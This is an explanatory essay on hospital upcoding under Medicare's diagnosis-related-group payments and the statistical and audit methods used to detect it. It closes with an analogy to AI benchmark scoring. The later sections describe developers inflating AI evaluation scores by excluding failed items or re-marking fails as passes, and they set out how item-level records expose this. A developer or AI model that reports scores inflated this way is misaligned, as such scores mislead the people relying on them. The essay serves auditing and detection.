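Doctors and nurses record a patient's symptoms, test results and treatment in a chart. A medical coder then translates the chart into standard codes for the main diagnosis, any other diagnoses and any procedures. Software called a grouper applies fixed rules to these codes and to facts such as the patient's age and sex. It assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of hospital stays that share one payment weight. Groups whose patients usually need more resources have higher weights.

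Dafny (2003), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, gives a simplified version of Medicare's formula:

payment = hospital's base rate × (1 + teaching adjustment) × (1 + low-income adjustment) × DRG weight.

The two adjustments raise payments to teaching hospitals and to hospitals with many poor patients, but most of the variation in payments comes from the weights. Between 1985 and 1996, the weights ranged from 0.09 for allergic reactions to 22.8 for liver transplants.

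Many diagnoses are split into two or three diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), based on whether the patient also has a complication or another illness. A single extra code can therefore move a stay into a higher-paying group. In 1988, for example, Medicare's weights for an irregular heartbeat were 0.5912 without complications and 0.8535 with them. At those weights, a hospital with a base rate of $6,000 and no adjustments would receive about $3,547 for a stay without complications and $5,121 for a stay with them.

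| Codes on the claim | DRG weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.5912 | $3,547 |
| Irregular heartbeat and one complication | 0.8535 | $5,121 |

The second code adds $1,574, or 44%. If the coder had overlooked a real complication, the higher payment is correct and the first claim was too low. If the chart doesn't support the code, the hospital has upcoded, meaning it put the patient in a better-paid category than his condition justifies. The insurer can't tell from the claim alone which of these happened. If the hospital treats 1,000 such patients a year and adds a complication code for 50 of them, it earns about $79,000 more.

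### How coding responds to payment

Pneumonia is often hard to tell apart from other respiratory infections, but in the 1990s Medicare paid about $2,000 more for the other infections. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) tracked the share of these patients whom hospitals assigned to the most expensive diagnosis-related group (DRG). Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained not-for-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

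After 1996, hospitals used the expensive code significantly less in response to lawsuits and bad publicity. Even if for-profit hospitals had attracted sicker patients, that would not easily explain the drop, because lawsuits and publicity could change how hospitals coded patients but not how ill the patients were.

Dafny used a change in Medicare's prices to separate coding from illness. Until 1988, many diagnoses had a pair of DRGs, and the better-paid one was for patients who had a complication or were over 69. Government analysts found that being over 69 raised hospital charges by only 4%, compared with 30% for a complication. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated the payment weights. On average, the higher weight in each pair rose by 11.3% and the lower one fell by 6.2%.

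A complication code was suddenly worth more, and the increase varied by diagnosis. There was no reason for patients' health to follow these price changes, but hospitals increased their use of complication codes most where the gap between the two weights had widened most. Dafny estimated that this response raised the share of patients with a complication code by 1.5 percentage points among younger patients and 2.2 points among those over 69. The response brought hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year.

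Care barely changed for patients in the affected groups. They did not have longer stays, more operations or more days in intensive care, although hospitals did spend more on planned admissions. Dafny also found that Medicare's mistakes in recalculating the weights had raised payments more than upcoding had. To correct those mistakes, Medicare cut all weights by 1.22% in 1990, which also reduced payments to hospitals that had not changed their coding.

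A more recent study, *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024), covers 37.9 million stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, stays coded at the highest severity level available for their diagnosis rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents.

To estimate how much of the rise came from changes in coding, Crespin and colleagues built a statistical model of how hospitals coded patients in 2011, using each patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses, length of stay and hospital. They then applied the model to later patients, adjusting for the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes. If hospitals had kept coding as they did in 2011, the rate would have reached only 19.4 per 1,000, a rise of 13%. The other 4.8 stays per 1,000, about two-thirds of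 the increase, might be due to upcoding. The researchers linked these stays to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019.

They call two-thirds an upper limit because later patients may have been sicker in ways their data did not show. They also define upcoding more broadly than most people would, counting fuller recording of real illnesses. One code for a specific type of heart failure appeared on 2.7% of heart-failure stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019. Official guidance on coding types of heart failure came out in 2017, so some of that rise may reflect more precise coding. On the other hand, the model's measure of earlier illnesses also depends on codes. If hospitals recorded those illnesses more fully too, later patients would look sicker than they were and the model would underestimate upcoding.

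### Infections recorded as present on admission

The closest parallel to excluding a failed benchmark item involves infections that patients catch in hospital. Since October 2008, Medicare has not let certain preventable complications acquired in hospital move a claim into a higher-paying DRG, as Hu, Chou and Wang (2016) explain in *Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*. The same complication can still raise the payment if the patient arrived with it. The hospital reports whether the patient did by marking the diagnosis as "present on admission" or not.

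Suppose the man with the irregular heartbeat gets a urinary infection from a catheter on his fifth day in hospital, and the infection counts as a complication. For the same diagnosis and treatment, Medicare pays $3,547 if the hospital correctly reports that the infection began during his stay, and $5,121 if the hospital marks it as present on admission.

Marking an infection as present on admission also lowers the hospital's reported infection rate. Medicare publishes these rates, and since October 2014 it has fined hospitals with high rates of hospital-acquired conditions. If 20 of 1,000 patients catch an infection in hospital and the hospital marks five of those infections as present on admission, its reported rate is 1.5% instead of 2%.

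The justification resembles the one for excluding a benchmark item, which is that the problem was there from the start and shouldn't count against the hospital or the AI system. The effect on the rate is closer to re-marking a failed item as correct, because the five patients stay in the denominator and now count as having avoided a hospital infection.

In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati looked for signs of this in Medicare claims from 2009 and 2010, focusing on bloodstream infections from central lines and urinary infections from catheters. Claims don't show where a patient really caught an infection, so the researchers compared states with different reporting laws. Eight states, including New York and Florida, already required hospitals to report medical errors and similar events in detail. Hospitals there had more reason to report accurately,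 because state officials could check their reports and fine them for deliberate misreporting.

Hospitals in the strict states also performed better on most measures of care, including death rates and the prompt removal of catheters. They should therefore have caused fewer infections and been quicker to spot those that patients brought with them. But after adjusting for patients' health and background, Bastani and colleagues found that these hospitals' claims reported about 0.5 more hospital-acquired infections per 1,000 stays and 1.2 fewer infections present on admission.

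Hospitals in the other states probably reported some of their own infections as present on admission or did not report them at all. Differences in patients' health can't easily explain both results. If patients in those states were more prone to infection, hospitals there should have reported more infections of both kinds.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals in the less strict states wrongly marked 10,817 infections a year as present on admission, or 18.5% of the 58,520 they reported that way. They consider this a low estimate because it assumes that hospitals in the strict states never wrongly marked infections as present on admission. The estimate also assumes that the adjustments captured every relevant difference between patients.

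Their estimate of the cost, about $200 million a year, is much less certain. Bloodstream infections account for $173 million of it, with a 95% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $989 million. The calculation also uses the average extra cost associated with each infection, which may differ from what Medicare pays for a higher DRG.

Two earlier reviews of patients' charts disagreed. One examined 80 records from the University of Michigan's hospitals and found that coders often listed hospital-acquired infections as present on admission. The other, by government inspectors, examined a few hundred records from across the country and found little evidence of upcoding. These infections are rare, so small samples can produce different results.

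None of this shows that hospitals misreport deliberately. A nurse may notice an infection without making clear to the coder when it began. Hospitals also typically have about 48 hours to detect an infection that a patient already had on arrival, and if they miss it they may have to report it as acquired in the hospital. Bastani and colleagues warn that heavier fines could increase misreporting, because hospitals with many infections would have more to gain from it and accurate hospitals would look worse by comparison.

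Reporting laws made no clear difference unless they required enough detail. Requiring information about the patient, such as a medical record number, appeared to help most, possibly because it let officials find the chart and check it.

### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents US hospitals, rejects the idea that rising severity codes are evidence of upcoding. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler treatment has moved to outpatient clinics. It also points to changes in coding guidelines and to AI tools that help staff record conditions more accurately, and adds that hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly.

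The move to outpatient care can make percentages misleading. If patients with mild illnesses no longer stay overnight, complex cases make up a larger share of the remaining stays even if nobody is sicker. This can't explain the rise that Crespin and colleagues found, because they counted the most severe stays per 1,000 residents. Their model also accounted for age.

AHA's main figure, a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, is less persuasive. AHA describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are, but it is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients. It would rise if patients were sicker or if hospitals added more codes for the same patients.

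AHA also accuses some insurers of "downcoding", or automatically reducing payments for more complex care without reading the chart. Hospitals then have to appeal, and AHA says insurers often reverse their decisions, though it doesn't say how often. An insurer that checks only expensive claims will find overpayments but miss patients for whom the hospital forgot to code a real complication, so the review favours the insurer.

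Insurers can gain from upcoding too. Medicare pays private insurers to cover some of its members and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. The AHA cites a 2025 report in which Congress's Medicare advisers said upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers.

### What AI coding tools have changed

Some hospitals now use AI scribes that listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Other AI tools suggest codes from the notes and test results, and newer ones can assign codes without a human coder. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reports that these tools could save time and capture more detail. But few independent studies have measured their accuracy, and their overall effect on health spending is uncertain.

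Insurers have published the most detailed figures so far. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims that Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers paid between April 2022 and March 2025. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

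The researchers picked the first group because its coding had grown quickly, so its faster growth is expected. These hospitals also started lower and ended higher, which is more informative because it shows they did more than catch up.

Wennberg and colleagues then compared how often hospitals coded anaemia after childbirth with how often they gave blood transfusions, a common treatment. In hospitals where use of the anaemia codes had grown by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with such a code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, but the share with a transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. This suggests that most of the newly coded patients were not seriously ill. Some may have had mild anaemia that hospitals had previously left uncoded.

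An audit of patients' charts gives stronger evidence of miscoding at one hospital group. Between 2022 and 2024, the group raised its use of the code from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. A Blue Cross insurer and one of its own obstetricians reviewed a set of these cases and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, the code was justified in fewer than 5% of the group's maternity stays. But the insurer had a financial interest in the result, and it chose this group because its use of the code had grown unusually fast.

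The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues point out that coding rose as hospitals adopted the tools, but DHInsights notes that the study doesn't identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), a hospital-side expert attributes the increase to more accurate documentation.

A second Blue Cross analysis, published in September 2026, found that complex cases rose from 37% of hospital stays in early 2023 to 40% in late 2025, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. The insurers put the added cost at $942 million. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports that $653 million of this came from about 55,000 extra complex cases, or roughly $11,800 each. In hospitals where coding had grown fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, yet patients used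 intensive care, transfusions and repeat surgery at similar or lower rates.

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the companies selling the tools blame the billing system rather than AI. They have a commercial reason to do so, but Dafny's study supports part of their argument. It shows that hospitals responded to higher prices for complication codes in 1988, when people did the coding. AI makes it cheaper to search every chart for another code, whether justified or not.

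### Comparing payment coding with benchmark scoring

The table matches coding practices with benchmark practices that have a similar effect. It does not compare the motives behind them.

| Payment coding | Benchmark scoring | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a code for a real complication that the first claim missed | Changing a false fail to a pass | The 16 completed tasks that Dong and colleagues found among 150 failed runs |
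| Adding a complication code that the chart doesn't support | Changing a correct fail to a pass | Incomplete repairs that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests |
| Searching charts only for codes that raise the payment | One-sided review | Browser Use's review of runs marked "failed" or "unknown", with no mention of checking the passes |
| Marking a hospital-acquired infection as present on admission | Excluding a failed item as impossible when it was only difficult | WebVoyager tasks that Akkil and colleagues judged difficult rather than impossible |
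| Reducing a payment without reading the chart | Failing an answer because software can't read it | The 56% of Qwen's TruthfulQA answers that a program counted as wrong |

Each developer that tested an agent on WebVoyager chose which tasks to remove, but hospitals can't each write their own coding rules. They follow published rules, and the grouper applies the same rules to every claim. The Nordic countries publish their grouper's rules as tables that a computer can read, so anyone can check how a set of codes leads to a DRG. Coders still have to use judgement, as the pneumonia cases show.

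Miscoding can also be fraud if a hospital does it intentionally or recklessly, as Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) explain in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers can sue a hospital that defrauds the government and receive compensation. Medicare also runs several auditing programmes. Benchmark scores have no comparable enforcement, so a developer that counts items generously mainly risks criticism.

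Finally, hospitals keep charts that insurers and government auditors can inspect. The insurer that audited the maternity cases could compare the codes with the charts, whereas outsiders can check an AI developer's verdicts only if the developer shares its records. Charts are imperfect evidence, though, because the hospital's own staff write them. GAO adds that some AI scribes don't store the recording or transcript of a consultation, which makes the notes harder to check. An auditor can rerun a benchmark test if the developer has kept the item and the system, but nobody can repeat a patient's stay to find out when an infection began.

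## How payment auditors find miscoding

A hospital or insurer that reports more illness than its rivals may be exaggerating, or its patients may really be sicker. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two imaginary insurers in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover Medicare members and earn more by recording more illness. At the first insurer, 5% of members have a certain disease, but the insurer reports it for 10%. At the second, 12% have it and the insurer reports it for about 14%. Half of the first insurer's reported cases are false, compared with about one in eight of the second's, even though the first reports the disease for a smaller share of its members.

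An auditor who chose to investigate the insurer with the higher rate would choose the wrong one. Auditors see only the reported rates, so they have to reread the charts or find something else to compare the codes with.

### Recoding charts blind

The most direct method is to have new coders work through a sample of charts without seeing the hospital's codes. The US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, did this in its *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), soon after Medicare began paying by DRG. The inspectors drew 239 hospitals at random from three size groups and took about 30 Medicare stays from each hospital, for a total of 7,050 charts. Clerks taped over the hospital's codes, a trained coder recoded each chart, and the official grouper software turned the new codes into a DRG. If the new DRG differed from the one Medicare had paid for, a doctor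 who didn't know the hospital's codes reviewed the chart. Coders were told to ignore honest differences of judgement.

The DRG was wrong in 20.8% of stays, and 61.7% of the errors resulted in overpayment to the hospital. In one type of error, every code is correct but the order is wrong. For example, a patient with chronic lung disease comes in for acute bronchitis, so the bronchitis should be listed first, which gives a payment weight of 0.7996. If the hospital lists the chronic disease first, the weight is 1.0412, or 30% more.

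The inspectors compared the 61.7% of errors that favoured hospitals with the 50% they would expect if errors were random. But careless coding doesn't always produce an even split. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a complication, and a careless coder miscodes 2% of the patients with one and 2% of those without. The coder adds 18 false complications and misses two real ones, so 90% of the errors favour the hospital without any bias. Studies from before DRG payment provide stronger evidence. They found more errors but no significant tendency to favour hospitals, and that tendency appeared after the codes began to determine payment.

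The imbalance had disappeared again by 1988, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update*, which repeated the test on 2,451 charts. The DRG was wrong in 14.7% of stays, and the errors were split almost evenly between the two directions. The last column below shows how far the share would typically stray from 50% if each error were equally likely to go either way, which is 50/√n percentage points for n errors.

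| Errors | Number | Share that overpaid the hospital | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, 1984–85 | 1,374 | 61.7% | 1.3 points |
| All errors, 1988 | 361 | 50.7% | 2.6 points |
| Doctor recorded the wrong diagnosis, 1988 | 227 | 43.2% | 3.3 points |
| Hospital put the diagnoses in the wrong order, 1988 | 96 | 66.7% | 5.1 points |

The even split in 1988 combined two opposite tendencies. Ordering errors still favoured hospitals, by more than chance would easily explain, while doctors' errors tended to cost hospitals money. An auditor who tested only the total would have missed this. The inspectors suggested that doctors were careful because they had to sign a statement that their diagnoses were correct. But doctors had already signed such statements in 1985, so the requirement alone can't explain the change.

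Missing charts can also bias the test. Hospitals failed to produce 229 of the 2,680 charts in the 1988 sample, mostly because they had lost or destroyed them. In the very unlikely case that every missing chart contained an overpayment, about 70% of the errors would have favoured hospitals. The remaining charts matched Medicare patients as a whole in age, sex and type of hospital, but an auditor still needs to know how many records are missing before trusting an even split.

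Because the hospital's own staff write the charts, reviewers also check whether the rest of a chart fits the diagnosis. If a doctor has recorded acute pancreatitis, for example, reviewers can look for complaints of pain, abnormal blood tests and orders for painkillers. The direction of the errors can't show why they occurred, and the inspectors said judging hospitals' motives was outside their study.

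### Comparing hospitals with their peers

Reading charts is slow, so auditors use claims data to decide where to look first. Shekhar and colleagues built a system that ranks hospitals by how unusual their claims are, without training on examples of known fraud. They applied it to 11.2 million Medicare hospital claims from 2017.

The system ranks hospitals using three comparisons. The first predicts the cost of each patient's hospital care from the patient's location and five years of medical history, then measures how much more each hospital costs than predicted. The prediction leaves out the diagnoses from the current stay because the hospital chose those codes itself. The second looks for hospitals that use particular diagnosis codes in unusual ways. The third compares each hospital's mix of diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) with the mix at hospitals that have similar patients and services.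 A voting procedure then merges the three rankings into one.

Shekhar and colleagues checked the result by searching US Department of Justice press releases about Medicare fraud for hospitals' names. About one hospital in 20 appeared, compared with 21 of the 50 that the system ranked highest, roughly eight times the usual rate. The other 29 may be innocent, or prosecutors may not have pursued them.

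This is good evidence that the ranking helps auditors decide where to look, but weaker evidence that it finds miscoding. The press releases also cover other offences, such as paying doctors for referrals. Medicare's contractors also search claims for unusual payments and can refer cases to prosecutors, so some matches may come from two similar searches finding the same hospitals.

A hospital can also look unusual for good reasons. Teaching hospitals that do research, for example, may have different claims from other hospitals. Peer comparison can miss miscoding when it is common. If most hospitals add the same unsupported complication code, they won't stand out, and an honest hospital may look unusual instead.

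### Using changes in payment rules

When the price of a code changes, auditors can look for miscoding without having to find an honest hospital for comparison. They measure how much hospitals' use of that code changed, then subtract the change over the same period for codes whose prices stayed the same. If use of the better-paid code rose more, and nothing suggests that patients' health changed in the same pattern, payment probably caused the difference. Auditors can then check whether treatment changed too.

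Dafny used this method to study the 1988 price change and found that hospitals had responded to the new prices. The inspectors' second sample covers stays in 1988, just after the prices changed, but they found no overall overpayment.

Both findings can be right. Dafny's estimate of the extra payments is less than 1% of the $52 billion that Medicare paid hospitals under this system in 1988. The inspectors' estimate of net overpayment had a standard error of about 0.5% of payments, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. Some of the extra codes may also have been accurate. A blind recoder would accept a real complication that the hospital had previously left unrecorded, but recording it would still count as a response to the price.

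Studying a rule change shows how hospitals respond on average, but it can't identify which codes are false. It also fails if something else changed at the same time, such as official coding guidance for the same diagnoses.

Auditors can run the same test in reverse when a rule removes a payment. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes how in 2024 Medicare stopped using malnutrition and angina to set payments to Medicare Advantage insurers, because of concern about how intensively insurers coded them. If insurers now report less malnutrition while patients' nutrition stays the same, payment probably encouraged some of the earlier codes. Those codes could still have been correct, because insurers may stop looking for real cases that no longer pay.

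Removing a diagnosis can also make it harder to predict what a patient's care will cost. Kaur and colleagues show mathematically that removing diagnoses only because they are easy to manipulate is generally not the best policy. Removing one makes more sense when another diagnosis that is harder to manipulate carries similar information.

### Finding a yardstick that coders can hardly influence

Auditors can check diagnosis codes against events that depend very little on what anyone writes in a record. A broken hip, for example, puts almost anyone in hospital, whatever illnesses their insurer has reported. If an insurer's members look much sicker in their diagnosis codes than in their unavoidable hospital admissions, the codes may be inflated. Wennberg and colleagues used blood transfusions in a similar way, comparing them with anaemia codes.

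Crowley, Stuck and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A quantitative method for detecting organization-level variation in healthcare payment risk score*. They chose 45 groups of hospital admissions that leave doctors little discretion. They then divided people in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, into ten bands by predicted spending. For each band, they predicted annual spending twice, once from diagnosis codes and once from the low-discretion admissions.

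The two predictions agreed closely on the original data. The researchers then simulated upcoding by adding false diagnoses in nine categories known to be vulnerable. The predictions based on diagnosis codes rose above actual spending, while those based on admissions were steadier. The gap exceeded the margin of error in nine of the ten bands at the lower level of upcoding, labelled 10%, and in all ten at the higher level, labelled 20%.

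The test needs a wider margin for healthier people, who have few such admissions. In the lowest-spending band, it flags the prediction from diagnosis codes only when that is about 22% above the prediction from admissions, compared with about 7% in the highest band. This means the test works for large groups but not for individual patients. Crowley and colleagues tried it only on upcoding they had simulated. A real insurer might prevent some admissions through better care, which would make its members look healthier on this test and its accurate codes look inflated.

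### Ranking organisations by their response to incentives

Chang and colleagues, who devised the example of the two insurers, also propose a way to tell which one exaggerates more. They assume that an insurer gains from reporting more disease but that exaggeration carries a cost, such as the risk of a penalty. Each insurer has its own level of reluctance, written λ. In the example, an insurer whose true rate is d chooses the reported rate x that maximises

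x − λ(x − d)².

The first term is the payment and the second is the cost of exaggerating. The best choice is x = d + 1/(2λ). The first insurer has a λ of 10, so it exaggerates by 5 percentage points. The second has a λ of 30, so it exaggerates by about 1.7 points.

An auditor can't calculate λ from x alone, because d is unknown. The first insurer's reported rate of 10% could be entirely false or entirely true. But the auditor can rank the insurers by comparing what each would report for the same people. For the second insurer's members, 12% of whom have the disease, the first insurer would report 17% and the second about 14%. Even without knowing the true rate of 12%, the auditor can tell that the first insurer exaggerates more.

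The auditor has to estimate what one insurer would have reported for another's members, because nobody can observe it. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how each insurer codes people of a given age, sex and medical history. The auditor then ranks the insurers by comparing every pair.

Chang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 20 organisations whose true λ they had set. When the organisations served very different populations, auditing the top seven in the causal ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual records. Ranking by coding rate did worse than choosing at random. When the organisations served similar populations, the causal ranking did no better than the search for unusual records.

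The evidence from real claims is much weaker. The researchers ranked US states by how readily healthcare providers in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes in similar patients, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that profit encourages upcoding. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and chance alone would produce about four that strong among 104 comparisons.

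The method also treats every difference in how organisations code similar patients as exaggeration, so a provider that is better at detecting diabetes would appear to be upcoding. As in Crespin and colleagues' model, the medical histories used to match patients depend on codes, so earlier upcoding could hide later upcoding.

### Separating false reports from real change

Insurers often say that they report more illness because they screen people more thoroughly or because their care changes members' health. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, try to separate these real differences from false reports. They reason that a real disease, unlike a false code, affects what happens to the patient later.

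Suppose reliable records show that a disease raises the chance of dying within a year by 20 percentage points. In an insurer's records, people with the code die only 15 points more often than similar people without it. If the disease is equally dangerous for the insurer's members, some of the people with the code must not have it. A quarter of the codes would have to be false, because 75% of 20 points is 15. In general,

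share of false codes = (E − O)/U,

where E is the effect the disease should have on people with the code, O is the difference actually observed, and U is the effect the disease would have on people without the code. In the example, E and U are both 20 points and O is 15.

Zapzalka and colleagues tested the method on people who had switched from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. They found similar people by comparing diagnoses from the year before the switch, which the private insurer had not influenced. As a check, they included two diagnoses that don't affect payment, which insurers have no reason to invent. The estimated share of false codes was close to zero for these two and clearly above zero for two that do affect payment, malnutrition and one other. For that other diagnosis, they also made separate estimates for five insurers, and two were clearly above zero.

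The result depends on several assumptions:

- The insurer reports every real case of a disease that affects payment.
- The records include everything that affects both a person's chance of having the disease and their chance of dying.
- The disease is as dangerous for the insurer's members as for similar people in the comparison data.
- The diagnoses in the comparison data are true.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. An insurer that screens thoroughly will find milder cases, and these patients will die less often, so the method would count some of their real diagnoses as false. The check with non-paying diagnoses only partly addresses this problem, because an insurer may screen mainly for diseases that raise its payments.

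The fourth assumption, that traditional Medicare gives no incentive to misreport, conflicts with the earlier study by Chang and colleagues, which used traditional Medicare to look for upcoding. Chang worked on both papers. If some traditional Medicare diagnoses are false, the disease will look less dangerous in the comparison data than it really is, and Zapzalka and colleagues' estimate of the share of false codes will be too low.

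### Auditing a sample and billing for the whole

Medicare audits its yearly payments to private insurers by checking the medical records of a sample of enrolled members. The insurer must produce a record to support each diagnosis under review, and coders decide whether it does. These audits do not cover payments for hospital stays.

Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members under one contract and auditors check 200 of them. If unsupported diagnoses raised payments by an average of $300 per person in the sample, the insurer was overpaid $60,000 for those 200 people. Extrapolation applies the sample average to all 50,000 members, which gives an estimated overpayment of $15 million. Without extrapolation, Medicare can recover only the $60,000, so the insurer has little to fear from an audit.

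Extrapolation also magnifies the uncertainty in the sample. If the standard deviation of overpayments across members is $1,500, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about $4.6 million to $25.4 million. With a sample of 35 members, the interval would include zero.

Another dispute is about errors in traditional Medicare, whose data the government uses to set the price of each diagnosis. Suppose a disease costs $2,000 a year to treat, but 10 of every 100 codes for it in traditional Medicare are false. The average cost per code is then $1,800. An insurer with the same error rate receives $180,000 for 100 codes and spends $180,000 on the 90 people who have the disease. If auditors then recover the payments for the ten false codes, the insurer is left with $162,000, which is $18,000 less than it spent.

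The "fee-for-service adjuster" was meant to allow for such differences. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, accepted the need for one in 2012, according to Mondaq's *The RADV Odyssey Extrapolation Vacated*. In 2023 CMS issued a rule that allowed extrapolation and removed the adjuster. CMS reasoned that the law requiring equal payment did not apply to audits and that other coding corrections made the adjuster unnecessary, according to Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*. The government expected to recover $4.7 billion over ten years, according to Healthcare Dive.

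The insurer Humana sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on September 25, 2025, ruling that CMS had changed its justification for dropping the adjuster without giving insurers a proper chance to respond. The decision was based on how CMS made the rule, not on whether extrapolating from a sample is statistically sound. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* concludes that audits already under way must go ahead without extrapolation and with the adjuster.

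The government appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case on October 5, 2026 (Fink, Rice and Karagodsky, 2026, *What CMS Audit Rule Means For Medicare Advantage Plans*). *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (Brewer, 2026) reports that the judges seemed to doubt that CMS had followed the proper steps. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no decision.

CMS has continued auditing in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* describes a January 2026 memo that announced a new round of audits about every three months, with samples of 35 to 200 people. Insurers may submit at most two medical records for each diagnosis, because one valid record is enough to support it. CMS plans to use AI to help its coders, but human coders will make any decision that could require an insurer to repay money.

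## Testing evaluation records for relabelling

Auditors can check a benchmark score against the item-level record, the stored log of each run with its item, output, verdict, time and any later change. This record is the nearest equivalent to the patient's chart that an insurer can request when it doubts a hospital's codes. An auditor who has the whole record can find every exclusion and changed verdict and work out how much they moved the score. Several of the tests resemble those used in payment auditing, and most require little more than counting.

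Suppose a developer runs its new system, A, on a benchmark of 500 items, and the grader passes 350, for a score of 70.0%. The developer then excludes 40 items as broken, of which A had failed 38 and passed two. The launch announcement reports 348 passes out of 460, or 75.7%, and mentions the 40 exclusions in a footnote. As with real footnotes of this kind, readers cannot tell whether the extra 5.7 points came from a careful clean-up or from dropping items because A failed them.

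### The records to request

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Original item list and its version | Whether counted and excluded items add up to the full benchmark, and whether anyone reworded an item |
| Every run, including aborted ones | Whether the developer retried failures or left out runs that crashed |
| The system's output in each run | Whether the verdict fits the answer |
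| First and final verdict for each run | How many fails became passes, and how many passes became fails |
| Who changed each verdict or excluded each item, and when | Whether that person could already have seen the results |
| Reason for each exclusion | Whether the reason is true of that item, and whether it also applies to items that stayed in |
| Grader version, including any instructions to an AI grader | Whether every system faced the same grader, and whether regrading the outputs gives the same score |

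The grader version can matter even when nobody has changed the verdicts. For example, Anthropic's corrected system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had described a grading change that the published BenchCAD runs did not yet use.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators who publish a score should also release each item's content, the test conditions, the model's responses and the score on each item. Every benchmark run already generates this data, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the total. An earlier version of the paper, *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares an overall score to an exam average reported without results for the individual questions.

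The researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, to show that such releases are practical. It stores each original item separately from the version the model received. A reader could use records like these to spot edits such as Skyvern's easier cookie-recipe task.

The paper mainly addresses whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. To detect relabelling, an auditor needs a history of changes as well as the four kinds of data the paper lists. If a developer releases only final verdicts, a fail re-marked as a pass looks like any other pass, and an item dropped before the release doesn't appear.

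One objection to releasing item-level data is that future models could train on the published items. According to the paper, evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access to verified people or delay the release. This is less of a problem in an audit, because the developer can show the record to an auditor without publishing it. Another objection is the extra work of converting, checking and uploading the data, though evaluators would not have to run the models again. Keeping a log of changes during a test also takes little work, but reconstructing one months later is hard.

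### Reconciling the counts

The auditor first checks that every item on the original list appears exactly once, either as counted or as excluded. In the example, the 460 counted items and 40 exclusions add up to the original 500. Browser Use's WebVoyager result would fail this check because its reported total was two tasks short.

The passes should also add up:

final passes = first passes − excluded passes + fails changed to passes − passes changed to fails.

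For system A, 350 − 2 = 348, which matches the announcement. The log contains no changed verdicts, so the exclusions explain the whole rise in the score. If the announcement had reported 355 passes, at least seven fails must have become passes, and the auditor would look for them in the log.

An audit should count runs as well as items. Suppose the log contains 512 runs for the 500 items because 12 runs crashed before A produced any output and the developer ran those items again. Those reruns are easy to defend. If the 12 runs had instead been completed failures, retrying them could have inflated the score. Gaps in the run numbers can also show that runs are missing.

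### Computing the full-set range

A reader can work out from the announcement alone that A's score on all 500 items is between 69.6% and 77.6%, depending on how it did on the 40 missing items. The score in the record is 70.0%. This is near the bottom of the range, so the exclusions raised the score by almost as much as any 40 exclusions could have. The highest score they could have produced is 76.1%, from dropping 40 failures and no passes.

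A failed 30% of the items, so 40 items drawn at random would include about 12 failures, typically give or take about three. The developer's 40 included 38 failures, too many for chance to explain.

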